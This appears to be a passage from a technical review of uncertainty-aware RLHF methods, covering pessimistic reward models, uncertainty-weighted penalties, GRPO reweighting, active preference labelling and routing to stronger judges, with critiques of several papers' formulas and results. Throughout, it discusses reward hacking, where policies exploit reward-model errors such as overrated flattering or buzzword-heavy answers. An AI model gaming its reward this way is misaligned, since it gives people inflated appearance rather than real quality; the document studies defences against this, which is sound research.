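*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that using different seeds, or even different models, doesn't guarantee different errors. Estimating the risk of shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

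### Charging more for uncertain changes

Instead of lowering the reward, a developer can make the KL penalty depend on uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, train the policy to maximise the average of

r − s² · log(π/π_ref),

where s² is the variance of the response's reward. Suppose training doubles the probability of two responses. If the variances are 0.5 and 4, the penalties are 0.35 and 2.8, so the uncertain response needs a much higher reward to justify the same increase.

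The researchers state that the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/(βs²)), up to a constant, and compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh return against risk. This formula is wrong when the variances differ, because adding 10 to every reward changes these factors by different amounts but leaves the objective's best policy unchanged. The correct solution subtracts a common baseline from every reward before dividing by the variance. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which optimise the objective directly.

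Training runs vary by chance, so Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty. In one experiment, the policy was GPT-2, the reward came from ten Gemma-2B reward models, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model measured true quality. The weighted penalty reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the original from 29% to 5%. Average quality was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

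In six further experiments, language models judged each response and gave it a range of scores. The share of policies worse than the original fell in all six, from 18–48% to 6–41%. Banerjee and colleagues report that every reduction is statistically significant, but the three smallest (one from 48% to 41% and two from 29% to 24%) are not significant in a standard test on 80 runs per method.

The setup of these six experiments also excludes shared bias. The training reward was a random draw from the judge's range, and the "true" reward was the middle of that range, so the errors always averaged out to zero.

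The new method's larger penalty for moving away from the original policy may explain part of its benefit. In the published algorithm, ordinary PPO multiplies the log ratio by 1, while the new method multiplies it by the variance. On the judges' scale of 1 to 100, a range 20 points wide has a variance of 33. The new method may therefore have kept policies closer to the original overall, which would make their quality vary less even if the variances carried no information about individual responses. Comparing it with ordinary PPO at the same average penalty would settle this.

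### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, don't estimate uncertainty at all. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it so that high scores survive only where the preference data supports them. It repeats three steps:

1. The original policy writes several responses to a prompt, 64 in most of the experiments, and the reward model picks its favourite.
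2. Training lowers the favourite's score relative to that of a typical response from a reference policy.
3. At the same time, training keeps the usual loss on the human preference labels low.

The second and third steps conflict when the labels support the high score. If annotators have often preferred concise summaries, lowering the score of a concise summary makes the model's predictions worse, which raises the loss and limits how far the score falls. If a summary scores highly only because of an accident of training, lowering its score doesn't make the predictions worse, so the score falls. The next round then tests whichever response now scores highest.

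Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model compared the results with summaries written by people:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic model did well despite moving very far from the original policy. How far a policy has moved is therefore a poor guide to whether it is exploiting the reward model. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the standard recipe of an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so on this task PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. On film reviews, where a classifier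 supplied the true reward, PET did better, scoring 98.3 compared with 91.8 for the standard recipe and 95.0 for DPO.

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection with the pessimistic model does nearly as well as selection with any other reward model, provided the preference data covers the responses that model would select. The proof assumes the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward. If annotators consistently favour flattery, the third step keeps flattery's score high.

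Pessimism can also work without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies with DPO and computes the reward implied by each policy's log ratio to the reference model. It centres each policy's reward using responses to the same prompt that the policy did not train on, so that the rewards are comparable across policies, and then applies the minimum rule to them.

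### Reweighting the responses in GRPO

GRPO compares responses within a group, so one unreliable score affects the advantages of all the others. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8. Another is long and full of bold type and buzzwords, but the reward model gives it 20. The group's mean is 9, so after standardisation the good response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the overrated one gets +1.66. Training therefore makes the good response less likely and the bad one more likely.

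UARM, their reward model with prediction intervals, converts the width of each interval into a noise variance nᵢ. It then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores. The remainder, V, is an estimate of how much the responses truly differ. The new advantage is

V / (V + nᵢ) · (rᵢ − group mean) / √V.

The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

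Pan and colleagues give no noise variances for the example, so assume 4 for three of the responses and 100 for the overrated one. The advantages they report imply a group variance of about 43.9. The average noise variance is 28, which leaves V = 15.9. The factor is 0.80 for the good response and 0.14 for the overrated one:

| Method | Good response (score 8) | Overrated response (score 20) |
|---|---|---|
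| Ordinary GRPO | −0.15 | +1.66 |
| UARM | −0.20 | +0.38 |

The overrated response now has less than a quarter of its former influence on the update. But UARM still compares every score with the plain group mean of 9, which the overrated score has inflated. The good response stays below that mean and receives a slightly larger penalty than before. The four advantages, which add up to zero in ordinary GRPO, now total −1.8, so most of the update makes responses less likely.

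Weighting each score by the inverse of its noise variance would address the cause. The group mean would fall from 9 to 5.5, and the good response would get a positive advantage.

The conversion from width to variance also contains an error. A 90% interval for a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre, so it is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645, which gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. If the true noise variances in the example were 4 and 100, UARM would use 16 and 400. The average over the four responses would be 112, which is more than the variance of the group. UARM would then treat the differences between responses as noise and set V to almost zero, and all four advantages would nearly vanish. Dividing half the width by 1.645 would fix this.

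An interval can also be wide because people disagree about a response. UARM would then weaken the training signal from that response, even if the reward model estimated its average rating precisely.

Pan and colleagues report no policy training, so it is unknown how often either problem would matter in practice.

### What pessimism costs

A policy trained on pessimistic rewards can miss unusually good responses. Suppose a familiar answer has a mean score of 1.5 and a variance of 0.1, and a novel one has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 3. The variance rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, so with λ = 0.5 the answers score 1.45 and 1.0, and the policy learns to prefer the familiar one. If the ensemble's means are right on average, the policy loses an average of one point of quality each time it makes such a choice.

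The winner's curse makes mean reward estimates less trustworthy after heavy selection, so the right amount of pessimism depends on how strongly the developer optimises. The experiments fit this pattern. The minimum and variance rules helped most when Coste and colleagues selected from thousands of responses and the labels were noisy, and made little difference in Eisenstein and colleagues' smaller searches. Xu and colleagues' policy did worse when they added a KL penalty, a second form of caution, to a pessimistic reward.

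Keeping a policy closer to its reference model in one stage of training can also lead to more reward hacking in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found this in reasoning models that first learned from a fixed dataset with DPO and then continued training on their own responses. Developers usually assume that staying closer to the reference model in the first stage makes the second stage safer.

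Pessimism cannot remove an error that all members share, as the earlier flattery example showed, and it can even make the worse answer score higher. Suppose an honest answer is worth 2, and the ensemble's scores for it have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. A flattering answer is worth 0, but every member overrates it by about 1.5 points, so its scores have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of only 0.1. The honest answer leads by 0.5 under the mean rule, but under the variance rule with λ = 1 it scores 1.0 and the flattering answer scores 1.4.

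## Choosing which comparisons to label, trust or send to a stronger judge

Pessimism lowers uncertain rewards without making them more certain. A developer can also use the uncertainty to decide which comparisons to send to a paid annotator or a stronger AI model for a better judgment, and which to leave out of training.

### Which labels are worth buying

An ensemble's average prediction can be 50% for both pairs in the earlier example, the two Faroese translations of a sonnet and the two answers about necklaces. For the translations, half of the members might predict a 10% chance that the first is preferred, while the other half predict 90%. For the necklace answers, every member might predict 50%.

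The sonnet pair is worth labeling. If a Faroese reader prefers the first translation, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the members that predicted this, and the average prediction rises to 82%. A second label favoring the same translation raises it to 89%. No number of labels would change the prediction for the necklace pair, because every member already predicts an even split.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a formula:

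information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

The entropy of a prediction p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese sonnet | half 10%, half 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
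| Necklace | all 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The result is how much a label should reveal about the model's parameters. Calculating this directly would require updating the model for every possible answer to every candidate question, but the formula uses only the current predictions. A rule based only on the entropy of the average prediction would give both pairs the same score. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which such rules repeatedly select noisy cases.

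*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that the formula takes no account of the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. Labels on Faroese poetry are wasted if no user ever asks for it. The formula also does not detect ignorance that all the members share. In the earlier dosage example, where every head predicts 50%, the information gain is zero even though doctors would agree on the label at once.

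### Epistemic neural networks and double Thompson sampling

Gleave and Irving found no benefit from labelling the pairs on which their ensembles disagreed most. Two years later, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that choosing pairs by uncertainty greatly reduced the labelling needed. They used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input called the epistemic index. Each value gives a different plausible reward function, and the variation in reward across values represents epistemic uncertainty. In their version, the index selected one of ten small heads on a frozen language model, Gemini Nano.

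For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the researchers compared several rules for choosing two of them to label. Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the heads. Double Thompson sampling picks one head at random and takes its favourite response, then draws further heads until one has a different favourite. With two heads and four responses, the rules can choose quite differently:

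| Response | Reward from head 1 | Reward from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −4 |

Infomax compares C with D because one head gives C a 2% chance of winning and the other gives it a 98% chance. But both heads rank C and D below A and B, so the label does little to help identify the best response. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B instead.

In the experiments, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 labels to match the quality that random sampling reached with 30,000. It also beat the best rule that used predicted rewards without uncertainty. The researchers simulated the human choices with a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. They measured quality by best-of-100 selection and did not train a policy.

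### Choosing pairs while the policy trains

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) extended this work at Google DeepMind to a policy that learns as the labels arrive. The policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained to follow instructions. The reward model starts from the same network and adds a main head to predict the reward and 100 ensemble members to estimate the uncertainty. Each member sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The fixed networks keep the members' predictions different where there is little data. These additions increase the parameter count by less than 5%.

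Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the 100 members predict the preference within all 120 possible pairs. The algorithm selects the pair with the largest variance in these predictions, as infomax does.
3. A simulated annotator chooses the better response in each selected pair, and the reward model learns from the 64 choices.
4. The policy learns from the updated reward model, using the labelled pairs as well as the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompts and to 64 new ones.

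In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy update multiplies the usual push on each response by its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half, plus a small constant that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, the multipliers without the nudge are +0.3 for that response and −0.3 for the other. A nudge of 0.05, an invented value, makes them +0.35 and −0.25. Earlier online methods collapsed after a certain amount of training, and the nudge prevented this without a lower learning rate. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters.

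With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training with 200,000. Offline training collects all its labels on the original policy's responses, then fits the reward model and trains the policy. The tenfold saving therefore reflects the combined benefit of online updates and uncertainty.

The researchers also tested online training without the uncertainty head, picking two of the 16 responses at random to label. This did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved the results further. The comparison is fairly clean, since the update rules are similar and the other methods did not benefit from a larger head like the one used for the uncertainty version's main reward. Asghari and colleagues call both gains enormous, but they plot the win rates as curves and don't state how many labels online training alone would need. Their results support a benefit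 from uncertainty, but the tenfold figure overstates it.

This study also used simulated human choices, which came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The model chose between responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, as the learning algorithm assumes, and also judged the final policies. The experiment therefore leaves out annotators who tire or share a bias that the simulator lacks.

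The paper's thousandfold reduction in labels is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both curves until 1 million labels with their method matched 1 billion with offline training. The offline experiments used 200,000 labels, so the projection extends to 5,000 times that number. Even if it is right, a thousand times as many labels may improve quality only modestly. Under the formula from Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain grows with the square root of log M, so going from 1 million labels to 1 billion raises the gain by only 22%.

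### Pairs that teach a reward model and pairs that teach a policy

Other recent studies found that infomax and double Thompson sampling can do worse than random selection. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared nine ways of choosing two answers to label. An ensemble of small heads supplied the uncertainty, and a language model supplied the labels. The researchers then used each resulting dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The gains over the starting model, in percentage points, included these:

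| How the pair is chosen | Answers to judge per prompt | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
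| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The study introduces two methods, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB. The first pairs the best answer under one random draw of the rewards with the worst answer under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper bound on the preference probability. Both favor pairs with a large difference in quality, which give DPO a clear signal. Ordinary double Thompson sampling tends to pair two strong answers, and learning to tell them apart improves the policy little.

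With 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs, the new methods produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models gained less, and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset. The methods reduce only the labelling, since they still generate 30 answers to every prompt.

Much of the improvement for policies probably comes from the quality gap between the paired answers rather than from the uncertainty. Always preferring a large Qwen model's answer to a small one's requires no labels, and it produced the best policy in the table but the worst reward model. A method that paired the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards and ignored uncertainty would show what the uncertainty adds, but none of the nine methods does this.

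The results also help explain why infomax worked for Asghari and colleagues. Their method trains the reward model on the most uncertain pairs but trains the policy largely on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, whereas DPO has to use the same pairs for both.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection in online DPO with policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The method chose prompts on which the policy's responses had high entropy, then pairs with a large gap in the reward implied by the policy. It did not consistently outperform random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent some collapses. With Gemma-2B and one of the judges, random selection lowered scores on general ability tests by an average of 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left them unchanged.

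This is evidence against one selection rule that doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem produces high entropy because many poems are possible, and the entropy stays high however many labels the developer collects.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can send a comparison to a language model that reasons at length before choosing, instead of buying a human label. Such a judge is often more accurate than a reward model but much slower. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used the judge only for comparisons on which the reward model had high epistemic uncertainty. A stronger judge helps little when people themselves disagree about which response is better.

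Their reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads two responses together and predicts the gap between their rewards. This avoids the arbitrary constant in single scores. Its uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a list of features calculated from the pair's embedding, λ sets the scale, and φᵀΣφ is a variance of the same form as the Bayesian linear head's. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, and otherwise the reward model's prediction stands.

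The researchers compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The running times are for the uncertainty rule:

| Test | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
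| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge captured 86% of its advantage over the reward model, in 55% of the time needed to judge every pair. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% captured 69% of the advantage. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so counting calls slightly overstates the time saved. Selecting by uncertainty still reached 89.2% accuracy on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

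The benefit for trained policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a policy with four responses per prompt, using the average predicted gap between each response and the other three. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone. Sending the most uncertain 18% of comparisons to the judge raised the win rate to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen comparisons raised it to 28.5%. The differences on two other tests were also small.

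The method converts each verdict from the judge into a fixed, large reward gap, which may limit the benefit. If it treats a verdict as 99% certain, for example, the gap is 4.6, so a comparison that was difficult for the reward model may affect the policy more than an easy one. The judge's wrong verdicts get the same large weight as its correct ones.

Routing also does not correct confident errors, because those comparisons never reach the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a stronger judge would correct them. They used two fast classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They collected Jev's most confident errors on seven datasets of graded ratings and gave those cases to three language-model judges. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about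 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

Sending the classifiers' uncertain cases to these judges saved more than half of the best judge's cost on most datasets. But accuracy was never more than 2.7 points above the best single judge's, even when the researchers used the test answers to choose the threshold. Xu and colleagues saw larger gains over their reward model because DeepSeek-R1 was much more accurate than it, and in their overall averages the combination never beat DeepSeek-R1 alone. The combination did beat it on RewardBench's chat questions, scoring 98.3% against 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 95.8% for the reward model, which is possible only if the two make different mistakes.

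### Filtering pairs that the policy generates

Some developers let a policy write new responses, have a reward model rank them, and train the policy on the resulting pairs. Nobody checks the rankings, so the reward model's mistakes can accumulate from round to round. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) filters the pairs with a method called UPO.

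UPO adds a classifier that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts whether the labelled winner really is better. It makes each prediction ten times with Monte Carlo dropout and calculates Houlsby and colleagues' information gain, B, from the results. The chance of selecting a pair for training is proportional to (1 − B)^μ, where μ controls how strict the filter is. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for three rounds and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench:

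| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.8% | 6.18 |
| DPO on the original labels | 9.1% | 6.79 |
| UPO without the uncertainty filter | 10.8% | 6.52 |
| UPO | 13.0% | 7.02 |

The filter accounts for a little over half of UPO's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval. Without it, the extra training made the policy worse than DPO on MT-Bench. The filter's contribution may be smaller than these results indicate, because the version without it trained for one round, according to the paper, while the full method's scores in the same table match its scores after three rounds. On mathematics problems, UPO improved accuracy by only about half a point over its baseline.

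In a separate check on pairs with known answers, the pairs UPO selected had fewer wrong labels than those selected by three simpler rules, one of which was to choose the pair with the largest reward gap. The differences ranged from about 3% to over 20%.

However, information gain is a questionable measure of whether a label is correct. B is zero for the necklace pair, where every prediction is 50%, so UPO gives it the highest possible weight even though its label is as likely to be wrong as right. B is also zero for a pair on which every run gives the labelled winner only a 5% chance of being better, so UPO treats that label as reliable even though the classifier strongly favours the other response. For the Faroese pair, B is 0.53 bits and the weight is 0.47 when μ is 1. The predicted probability that the label is correct would separate these cases better.

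The published loss also gives too much weight to reversed labels. It mixes the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for the reversed label, much as label smoothing does, and gives the reversed label a weight of 1/(P + 1), where P is the pair's chance of selection. Since P is at most 1, the reversed label gets at least half the weight, and nearly all of it in a large dataset, where P is small. Taken literally, this formula would train the policy to prefer the worse response, so the experiments presumably used a different one.

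Filtering by information gain also discards the pairs that the model would learn most from if they were labeled correctly. The Faroese pair is worth labeling if a developer can pay a Faroese reader, but UPO makes it less likely to appear in training.

Keeping every difficult pair can do harm too. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on overly difficult examples lowered the win rate by 9.4% in experiments with four models. It measured difficulty by validation loss, which is high when a trained model predicts an example's label badly. A high loss can come from a wrong label, real disagreement between people or a distinction that the model hasn't learned yet. Having several careful annotators label each of a few hundred of these pairs would show which cause is most common and whether the rest are worth labelling.
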